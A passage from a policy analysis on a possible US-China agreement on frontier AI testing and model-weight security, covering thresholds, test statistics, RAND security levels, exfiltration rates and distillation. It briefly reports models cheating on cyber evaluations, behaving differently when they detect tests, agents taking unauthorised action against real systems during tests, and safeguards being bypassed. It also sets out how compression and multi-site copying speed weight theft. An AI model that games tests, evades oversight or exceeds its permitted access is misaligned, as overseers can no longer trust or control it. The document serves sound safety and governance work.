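The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opened a second route, based on a classified cyber benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough on it to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government 30 days of access to these models before releasing them to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier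 models*. The order does not cover biology or loss of control.

Officials finished the detailed framework by their 1 August deadline but would not say what was in it, as Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). In November the administration declined to give key documents to a non-profit group that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

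Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The company needed a licence even for foreigners on its own staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers, including Americans. The department lifted the requirement on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

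Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* relies on Anthropic's description of the order because the government did not publish it. Outsiders cannot tell which test result, if any, prompted the order. It is also a poor template for a safety clause because it restricted access by nationality. It would have left a dangerous model available to American criminals, and Chinese negotiators would probably regard a similar rule as a trade restriction.

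### Compulsory filing in China

Chinese law applies when a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that some services need an assessment and filing before launch, and that providers have continuing duties afterwards to control content, protect users and label AI-generated material. Regulators can also inspect the training data, how it was labelled and the algorithms, he said.

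In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026), who favours parallel national rules, describes a system of compulsory registration and testing that China built over four years without dramatically slowing its companies. He thinks Americans could learn from it. The early rules dealt with what AI wrote and spread online, and regulators have since extended them to companion chatbots and begun to cover agents.

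Chinese guidance goes further than Chinese law. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from a national standards committee on cybersecurity, covers models that deceive their evaluators, break out of test environments or improve themselves. It recommends that developers check safety during training. But Zhao stressed that it gives outside evaluators no enforceable right of access.

Chinese researchers have also run tests much like the American ones. In 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which covered 18 models from several countries and seven areas of risk: cyberattack, biology and chemistry, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between models. For each area, the laboratory set a yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable danger. No model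 crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattack. Most crossed the yellow line for manipulation, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry. Models have improved so much since then that the cyberattack result is of little use, but the method could still serve as a Chinese starting point for a joint text.

### Which models the clause covers

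China's trigger for testing is offering a service to the public, which is easy to apply because there is a company to hold responsible and a launch date to work back from. However, it leaves a large gap. Many leading Chinese companies release their models by publishing the weights, and Zhao pointed out that this may not clearly count as providing a service. The American trigger is a level of cyber ability, which is closer to the danger. But officials have to test a model to learn whether it has reached that level, so a company that doesn't volunteer its model won't find out whether the model qualifies.

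The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A government can estimate that number before a model exists. But it is a rough guide to danger, and it becomes rougher as developers learn to build capable models with less computing power. American chip controls have given Chinese companies particular reason to do this.

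A short public test could instead determine which models need full testing. Any model that did at least as well as a named older model would need it, however the company planned to release it. A company could cheat by training a model to do badly on the short test or by calling a new model an update. Either trick would be visible because a model near the top of public rankings would be missing from the list of tested models.

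The clause also has to define "release". The American 30-day period ends when the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, which can be well before the public gets it. If an agreement counted only the public launch as release, dozens of companies might already be using an untested model by then. Neither the American order nor the Chinese filing rules require a test before a company uses a model in its own laboratories. Amodei's argument about AI that builds its successors concerns this internal use, but a rule covering it would need far more access to companies than either government now has.

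### Which dangers to test for

Cyberattacks are the easiest danger to test for. Testers build a practice network or choose a piece of software, tell the model to break in and see whether it succeeds. They still have to read the records of each run, because a model may find a shortcut that lets it pass without having the skill being tested. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

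Testers cannot responsibly have a model help make a pathogen and then check whether the pathogen works, so they measure biological and chemical abilities with substitutes, such as exams in laboratory science or trials in which beginners attempt harmless laboratory work with a model's help. In December 2025 the British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AI systems were outperforming researchers with doctorates on the exams and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them. It is uncertain how well such results predict whether a model could help someone make a weapon, which may be why the Shanghai researchers could not give a firm answer.

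Tests for loss of control measure whether a model can copy itself to other machines or escape from a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what it can reach. AISI has published benchmarks for both. It is harder to establish whether a model would do these things without being instructed to. Models can behave differently when they detect a test, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of what a model will do after release than a demonstrated ability is of what it can do.

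Each side has some work to build on in all three areas, although the June order covers only cyber abilities and China's binding rules were not designed for any of them. If negotiators can start with only one area, they could choose cyberattack, which has the clearest pass mark, or biology, where the two governments share the strongest interest because neither gains when an amateur makes a pathogen.

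For each danger, the testers should report one result with safeguards off and one with safeguards on. The first shows what harm a thief or a careless developer could cause. The second shows how long a skilled attacker needs to get around the safeguards. According to the British report, AISI found a way past the safeguards on every system it tested, but the time its specialists needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next.

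### A British test of two OpenAI models

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of its hardest cyber test so far, a simulated network called Zero Energy, belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI spent five months on the network, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design and found no complete route to the target. AISI's earlier networks contained a deliberate weakness for the model to find, but this one did not.

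Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the fullest account of the set-up. The network has three separately administered sections, for the company's offices, its system administrators and its researchers. Its defences include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and software that monitors individual machines for attacks. Each model started on a computer with ordinary hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no password. Its only instruction was to obtain the stored, scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research section. It had no human help or internet access.

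| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a fault in the computing equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The "five hours" in many headlines refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to pass. Both successful models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to check them and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

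Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching. One Windows feature that protects passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services. Most importantly, a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

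AISI calls the results a lower bound on what the models can do, because better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them. In the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, one model failed every time to breach a network that its successors breached every time.

Diario TI reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, shortly before OpenAI released it. The test took only a few days to run, so the American window of 30 days looks long enough for a test that already exists. It would be far too short to build a new one, which took AISI five months. The two governments would need to keep harder tests in reserve and replace them often. Otherwise, models will soon pass all of them, and the results will no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a very dangerous one.

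### Who runs the tests

A company knows its own model best but also has the strongest reason to report good results. Government testers have less to gain from a launch, but they depend on the company for access and may not have enough staff. Under Amodei's plan, an independent assessor with continuing access inside the company, called an embedded evaluator, would follow the model through training. As Zhao pointed out, Chinese regulators can inspect data and algorithms but have no such arrangement, and the United States does not require one.

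Independence is a problem inside government too. Mingyan Liu (2026), in *Strengthening EO 14409’s Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment*, objects that the NSA both sets the American standard and judges models against it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. Liu would bring in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and take no money from AI developers, and leave the final decision with the agencies. The extra review would take time, but it is worth having because it could catch errors like the misconfigured router at AISI, which the institute missed when it reviewed its own set-up.

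Each government will almost certainly insist on testing its own companies' models. To check whether their tests measure the same thing, American and Chinese teams could each test the same open-weight models, one from each country, and compare scores. A large difference between their scores for one model would show that a "pass" meant different things in the two countries. Neither side would have to give the other access to a secret model. CAISI and AISI did something similar in July, when they jointly evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found it behind the leading closed American models on cyber ability.

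The clause should also require tests to be run under safe conditions. During a cyber evaluation this year that was meant to be routine, AISI's agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute has since changed its security. If a Chinese or American test escaped in the same way, the other country could mistake it for an attack.

### Where the thresholds lie

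OpenAI's internal rules show how a developer can put a capability threshold into words. A model reaches the "High" level for cyber ability if it can write working remote attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or if it gives meaningful help with complex, stealthy break-ins, as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Plans to Offer AI Models’ Enhanced Capabilities to Cyberdefense Workers*. According to OpenAI, a model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal.

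Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level and was strengthening its precautions. The rule that precautions apply until testers have ruled out a dangerous ability may be more useful to a drafter than the definitions, because under it poor testing delays the release. If precautions applied only after testers had proved the ability, a government that tests badly would never have to apply them.

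Words such as "many" and "hardened" still leave room for argument. The two governments could reduce disagreement by tying each level to a named test, as Shanghai AI Laboratory did when it tied its yellow and red lines to particular experiments. They would then have to agree how many times to run each test, because results from a small number of runs can be badly misleading.

Suppose the threshold is a 1% chance of breaking into a reference network in a single run. A tester runs the model 10 times and it fails every time. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

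*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 10 runs, the limit is about 26%, so the model could succeed one time in four and the tester might have missed it. The next table gives the limit for larger samples, with the rough cost and computing time if each run resembled GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in the British test.

| Runs without a success | True success rate could be as high as | Cost at $168 a run | Total running time |
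|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $1,680 | 154 hours |
| 30 | 9.5% | $5,040 | 462 hours |
| 100 | 3% | $16,800 | 1,540 hours |
| 300 | 1% | $50,400 | 4,620 hours |

A tester with seven copies of the network could finish 300 runs within 30 days. The actual cost might be higher, because a failing model may keep going until it uses up its budget, and the formula assumes that the runs are independent. Even so, the cost would be small for a government.

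Partial success is just as hard to interpret from a small sample. In April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an easier British network, and AISI recorded 3 successes in 10 attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts on Zero Energy are clearer, because they imply a true rate above roughly 78%.

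Even a 1% success rate can matter, because an attacker can keep trying. A hundred attempts at 1% each give a 63% chance of at least one success. Failed attempts on a live network might alert its defenders, but nobody would be alerted when someone searching a downloaded program for flaws fails to find one. The agreement could therefore require more test runs for abilities that an attacker can practise in private.

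Extra runs do not help if every run is too short. AI systems process text in pieces called tokens, and testers usually cap the number a model may use. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only when allowed more than 10 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate*. Success on software tasks rose by about 25% when the cap was raised from one million to 10 million. No model had completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73 million. If a tester had stopped each run at 10 million, even 300 runs would probably have produced only failures, making the wrong conclusion look more certain.

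The agreement should therefore fix the token budget, the tools and the number of runs along with the pass mark. A government could still test poorly, by accident or on purpose. It would be a sign of this if outside testers repeatedly found much greater abilities after release than the government had reported before it. The agreement's verification rules should cover whether the official tests took place at all.

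### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

The mildest rule would require the developer to strengthen its safeguards and pass a second test before release. A stricter rule would limit the model to approved users, and the strictest would keep it off the market. The June order encourages something close to the approved-users rule, with early access for trusted partners such as operators of critical infrastructure. Early access is meant to let a bank or a hospital repair its systems before criminals get the same tool.

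The choice of partners has drawn criticism in the United States. Liu notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing them. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, feared that an administration could use the power to choose against companies it had quarrelled with, according to Tom's Hardware. Rivalry between the two countries adds a further difficulty. Chinese hospitals are unlikely to be among America's trusted partners, or American ones among China's, so an early-access period would protect one country and leave the other exposed. Because both countries run much of the same software, the two governments could reduce the problem by ensuring that fixes for widely used software reach its makers before the model's general release.

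These measures work for a model that stays on its developer's computers. With an open-weight model, the version in use may not be the one that passed the test, because users can strip out its safeguards or retrain it. In October, AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight biology models was effective, but that the protection did not necessarily survive retraining. Testers can partly allow for this by retraining the model themselves, as an attacker would, and applying the threshold to the result. If the retrained model crosses the threshold, the developer must decide what to do before publication. The wider dispute over open-weight models is a matter for the rules on securing model weights, but the two countries need to settle soon how the testing clause treats these models, because Haigh expects them to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during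 2027.

Mark MacCarthy, one of the two Brookings authors who favour modest expert meetings, has also described a more ambitious system that those meetings might lead to. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026), he proposes that a neutral technical body write standards on cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would test every model against these standards and certify those that passed. The United States would enforce this for open-weight models by barring cloud companies and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face from hosting foreign ones without an American safety certificate. China could set up a similar system or rely on the American one.

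The proposal applies the check to a few large hosting platforms, which a government can regulate much more easily than millions of users. Chinese developers could also benefit, because American companies use their models heavily and a certificate could protect that business from an outright ban.

A hosting rule that covered only foreign models would conflict with China's demand that American rules apply equally to American companies, although a drafter could fix that by requiring certificates for all open-weight models above the threshold. Altered copies are a harder problem. Users constantly retrain models and upload new versions, and auditors could not test them all. A platform might accept small changes under the original certificate, but then a dangerous version could pass as a small change. People could also download uncertified models from sites in other countries. If downloads moved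 to those sites after the rule took effect, the certificates would restrict what platforms host without controlling which models people use.

### What each side tells the other

A good test for a dangerous ability can help someone gain that ability. If a biology test contained the laboratory steps at which beginners usually fail, along with the correct solutions, a developer could train a model on those solutions and a terrorist could read them. Sheehan accepts that safety and capability are hard to separate in some areas, and suggests weighing the gain in one against the gain in the other. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he argues, Americans should want even an adversary to adopt it. Where technical detail is too risky to share, officials could discuss only their broad approach.

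Nobody can measure safety and ability precisely enough to apply those percentages, so officials would probably have to sort information by type in advance. One possible division follows.

| Information | Share it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Which dangers the testers examined, and whether the model crossed a threshold | Yes, before release if possible | Gives warning without explaining how to reproduce the ability |
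| Number of runs, token budget, state of the safeguards and known errors | Yes | Lets the other side judge how much a result is worth |
| Ways to keep agents inside a test and to spot cheating | Yes | Makes testing safer and adds little to a model's ability to attack |
| Overall scores | After release | Earlier disclosure could reveal a company's plans |
| Test questions, solutions, attack tools and full records of successful runs | No | Could train a model or guide an attacker |
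| Unrepaired software flaws found during tests | Only to whoever can repair them | Either government could use them for spying |

Private testers already publish results that show how quickly the danger is growing without revealing how to carry out cyberattacks. Irregular, a company that evaluates models' cyber abilities, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that success on its hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, and that neither model solved a challenge in the top "Elite" category. The report withholds the technical details.

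Governments may still object that test results reveal national strengths. If China reported that a model had crossed a cyber threshold, American intelligence would learn how advanced Chinese models were, and China would learn the same from an American report. These reports would reveal less than they seem to, because OpenAI already announces when its models may have reached its highest danger level, and AISI publishes results on both American and Chinese models. Reports on models that a company or an army keeps secret would reveal more, but neither side is likely to make them, and a clause requiring them would invite false reports.

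American secrecy is a more immediate obstacle, because Washington can hardly give Beijing its classified threshold. The two sides could instead write a shared threshold in plain words and tie it to a test they design together. Each would keep its secret benchmark for its own use. Joint design would also meet Cai Cuihong's demand for reciprocity.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science already provides a forum for the technical work. It met in Seoul in July to discuss best practice, but China was not among its founding members. Chinese testers could be invited to join it, or the two countries could set up a smaller bilateral group, which would be quicker to start and easier to keep confidential. In either case, the reports that each government sends should occasionally show that a model has crossed a threshold. If no report did so for a year while outside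 testers kept finding dangerous abilities in the same models, the thresholds would be too high or the testing too weak.

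## Protecting model weights from theft and uncontrolled spread

Testing a model does little good if someone then steals its weights, because the thief can remove the safeguards and run it where the developer can't monitor it. The US and China both have reason to want frontier models well guarded, but each suspects the other of being the most capable thief. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, gives some sense of the scale of state hacking. It reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and that the director of the FBI implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers.

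A promise not to steal models would resemble the 2015 understanding on trade secrets, which American officials said China had broken within three years. It would also be harder to keep, because a government that fears an attack on its power grid by a rival's model has a defensive reason to obtain a copy and study it. Neither side could easily tell whether the other was complying, since many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the most advanced state attacks they knew of had almost never become public.

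The two countries could much more easily promise to keep models away from criminals and terrorists, because neither country's spies would have to give anything up. In May, Bessent described the planned "protocol" in these terms, and in October China's commerce ministry gave misuse by non-state actors as a reason for new export controls. The two promises overlap, however, because a government can lose what it has stolen or built. In 2017 the WannaCry attack, which used a hacking tool taken from the NSA, infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. An agreement should therefore require each side to guard every copy it holds, "however obtained", which a government could accept without admitting that it had stolen anything.

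### How weights get out

RAND lists 38 methods that a thief could use to get at a model's weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. Attackers have already used most of these methods against other targets.

Intruders often start with systems far from those that hold the weights. The breach of LastPass, a password storage company, began with a known flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. Data centre security would not have prevented that first step.

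RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders, who may be bribed, blackmailed or planted by a foreign intelligence service, are a serious danger. Companies do not always claim they can stop them. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its most capable models at the time, so it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state.

People who work for an AI company's suppliers can also gain unauthorised access to its models. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an access key. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the contractors could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the filters that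 block dangerous biology. They did not take any weights. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but only learned about it from an outside tip.

Developers can also lose control of a model by sharing it too freely. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to a language model, and copies soon circulated online. A model from the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024. RAND counts at least one of these leaks, and arguably both, as the irreversible loss of one of the most capable models of its time.

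### Five levels of security

RAND sorted defences by the attackers they should be able to stop, and companies and researchers still use its five security levels (SL).

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
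| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Several people to approve sensitive access, a programme against insider threats, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, isolated storage, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from outside networks, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

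In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo has since proposed a national effort to reach it. The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the top two. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most.

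They did agree that confidential computing is valuable. With this technique, a chip keeps data encrypted in memory while working on it, so someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read the weights. In 2024, RAND thought it was feasible in the near term but not ready for everyday use.

These levels suit an agreement fairly well because SL3 is roughly the level needed to stop criminals, and SL4 the level needed to stop states. Requiring SL3 would protect models from the attackers both governments fear, while leaving each government's intelligence services free to try to steal the other country's models. A company that wanted protection from the other government would have to go beyond SL3 on its own.

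### What companies report in 2026

Companies describe individual precautions but rarely say which security level they meet. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker could offer only a personal estimate because no laboratory states its level publicly.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest to naming a target. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for any developer whose models could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, or could greatly speed up AI research. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company previously promised to pause development if it could not implement the required protections. Anthropic now argues that some of these promises make sense only if competitors match them,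 because it might otherwise fall behind less careful companies.

That is an argument for a common standard, which would keep careful companies from being put at a competitive disadvantage. The policy also suggests that developers bound by the same credible safety regime would not need to protect their weights from each other. This could save competing American companies some money, but it would not help much between the United States and China, because no regime restrains spying between them.

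OpenAI reported in August that it was raising security in the environments where it trains and tests models, at "great cost" and with delays to its research. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the security controls in that framework, which was written partly for European law, follow recognised standards such as ISO 27001 and include encrypting unreleased weights in transit. An ISO certificate shows that a company manages security systematically, but not whether it could stop a criminal syndicate, let alone a foreign intelligence service.

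Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes several incidents, in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests, partly to "a failure of operational security". No thief was involved, but a model that can break into other people's computers might also break into the server that holds its own weights. A modern standard should therefore treat AI agents as possible insiders, whereas RAND's 2024 list was mainly about human attackers.

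### How long it takes to copy a model

Weights have one physical property that helps the defender, which is that there are a great many of them. If a model has *N* parameters, each stored in *b* bytes, and at most *r* bytes a day can leave the building, copying it out takes

*T* = *N* × *b* / *r* days.

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. If no more than one gigabyte a day can leave the servers that hold it, a thief would need about 1,000 days to copy it out, and by then the model would be well behind the frontier.

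A limit on outgoing data works against attacks that nobody has foreseen. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an intruder cannot have taken more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method. Hardware has to enforce the limit, because an intruder who controls the software could switch off a limit set there. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) recommends hardware caps for this reason, sized to the model and the expected attacker. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic already limits outgoing data.

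A thief can shorten the 1,000 days by compressing the weights before copying them out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary research suggesting that weights could be compressed to about one bit per parameter, an eighth of the size in this example. The compressed copy would work less well, but the thief could repair some of the damage by retraining it. If the developer runs the same model in several data centres, the thief could also save time by copying a different part of the weights from each.

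| What the thief copies | Total data | Time at 1 gigabyte a day from each site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, from one site | 1,000 GB | 1,000 days |
| The same model compressed to one bit per parameter | 125 GB | 125 days |
| The full model, in pieces from 10 sites | 1,000 GB | 100 days |
| The compressed model, in pieces from 10 sites | 125 GB | 12.5 days |

The agreement should therefore limit the total that can leave all of a developer's sites, and should assume that the thief compresses the weights.

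A low limit is also awkward for a company with many customers. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so one gigabyte a day allows about 250 million tokens. A company that sends its customers 100 billion tokens a day would need a limit of about 400 gigabytes, and a thief who could use all of that capacity could copy a one-terabyte model in two and a half days. This is roughly why RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought they would be useless and ruinous for ordinary customers.

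*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* describes a partial solution. Text compresses much better than weights do, so a company could compress its answers before they leave and set a lower limit on outgoing data. It could go further by having its strongest model send out only a few bits of guidance, which a weaker model outside the protected area would turn into full answers. *Verifying LLM Inference* adds a rule that every message leaving a server must match an incoming request, which makes it harder for an intruder to send weights out unprompted.

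Output limits are most practical for unreleased models, which have few users and may be the most dangerous to lose. These limits don't stop an employee from walking out with a storage drive, so the higher RAND levels also ban personal devices near the machines.

Securing model weights does not protect know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) finds that some of the methods behind better AI can be learned from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so a country that guarded its weights perfectly could still lose much of its lead. This matters less for a safety agreement than for industrial policy, because a criminal group with good ideas still needs enough computing power to train a model, while one with stolen weights needs only enough to run it.

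### Distillation

A company can distil a rival's model by asking it a large number of questions, without breaking into anything or obtaining the weights. The copy may be weaker than the original, but distillation costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch.

On 8 September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from the models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies had allegedly hidden their locations by using resellers known as transfer stations, and spread their requests over many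 accounts. The agencies also said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, one of China's most capable models. China called the accusation "groundless", according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

The advisory gives many details but little evidence that an outsider could check, and some of the details are inconsistent. It dates DeepSeek's copying for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, and R1's release to early 2025. Yet its list of copied models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Later versions of V3 might explain the discrepancy, but DeepSeek could not have used either model to train the original R1. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published. These problems give a Chinese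 negotiator an easy reply, though they do not show that the accusation is false, and American companies had made similar complaints before.

Americans use distillation too, but that doesn't fully answer the accusation against the Chinese companies. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's output to train models at xAI, his own company. The agencies themselves call distillation a legitimate technique and object to the scale, the disguise and the breach of the companies' terms of use.

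A weight-security clause should leave out distillation. If the agreement counted distillation as theft, Beijing would have to accept the September accusation to sign. Lim and Kok quote George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, who thinks later meetings could take up sensitive subjects like this. Until then, the two governments could handle distillation as a commercial dispute.

Customer anonymity is one part of the problem that belongs in a safety agreement, because a transfer station that hides a Chinese company from Anthropic could also hide a terrorist. Both governments could require resellers of the most dangerous models to check who their customers are. Beijing would find this uncomfortable, because Chinese researchers use American models through overseas proxies and, according to MacCarthy, the authorities have tacitly allowed it.

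Some American countermeasures could also interfere with safety work. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies advise companies to secretly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, or switch those users to weaker models. Evaluators send thousands of questions in quick succession, which can look much like distillation. If a Chinese institute testing an American model were unknowingly switched to a weaker one, it would underestimate the danger. The companies should exempt evaluators named by both governments from these measures.

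### Models that anyone can download

Most leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so nobody needs to steal them. American companies use these models widely, and Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding tool Cursor are among the users. MacCarthy cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many models. Chinese companies' models also make up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, which is banned in China, according to Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper in The Wire China.

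Loke and Casper think open-weight models are the most promising subject for US-China cooperation, because researchers anywhere can test them without trusting the developer or asking for access. Few other parts of an agreement would be as easy to check. They propose a working group of technical experts that would begin by exchanging concerns and might later write shared standards for high-risk models. They believe both governments want open models to flourish and would suffer if a disaster turned the public against those models.

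Open weights also protect users from being cut off. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, customers around the world lost access to Fable. MacCarthy thinks this will make it hard to persuade other countries to rely only on American AI. If a hospital in Kenya runs a copy of an open model on its own computers, nobody else can switch it off. The hospital can also use the copy to look for flaws in its software without sending private data abroad.

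The case against openness is that publication cannot be undone. In July Amodei set out Anthropic's position during a dispute over whether Washington should ban Chinese open models. He opposed a ban and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good, but pointed out that it is also very hard to put guardrails on published weights or monitor their use. He disputed a claim in an open letter from technology companies that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that in biology a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

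That argument is weaker for cyberattacks, since a software company can sometimes repair a flaw within days. An agreement could therefore be stricter about publishing models with dangerous biological abilities than about publishing those that are good at hacking. Amodei wants to decide case by case, using the same compulsory tests for open and closed models. He thinks China might agree because biological weapons threaten it too.

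In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi argues that a law cannot let anyone publish any open model and also prevent catastrophic misuse of those models, a conflict that testing alone cannot resolve. Some open-source advocates nevertheless objected to the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, because a regulator might later change the bill's thresholds. Better technology might ease the conflict. Amodei mentions research on training models in separable parts, which might let a developer leave out the dangerous ones. But AISI found that retraining can undo the removal of dangerous biology data, which is a reason for caution.

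American officials have often criticised the safeguards on Chinese models. In 2025 tests, CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models. Common tricks for getting around safeguards worked on it 94% of the time, against 8% for comparable American models, according to QOSHE's *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a reprint of a Foreign Affairs article. R1-0528 is now well over a year old. The joint American and British evaluation of Kimi K3 in July 2026 is more recent, but its main published finding was about hacking ability, so it can't show whether Chinese safeguards have improved. Safeguards are also a poor way to compare models with published weights, because users can remove them.

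Two House committees were investigating the security risks of Chinese models in July, according to MacCarthy, and some state attorneys general were urging Congress to ban the models from all government devices. A ban might protect the government from a hidden flaw in a Chinese model, but it would do little about criminals, who could still download the same model.

### Is China closing its strongest models?

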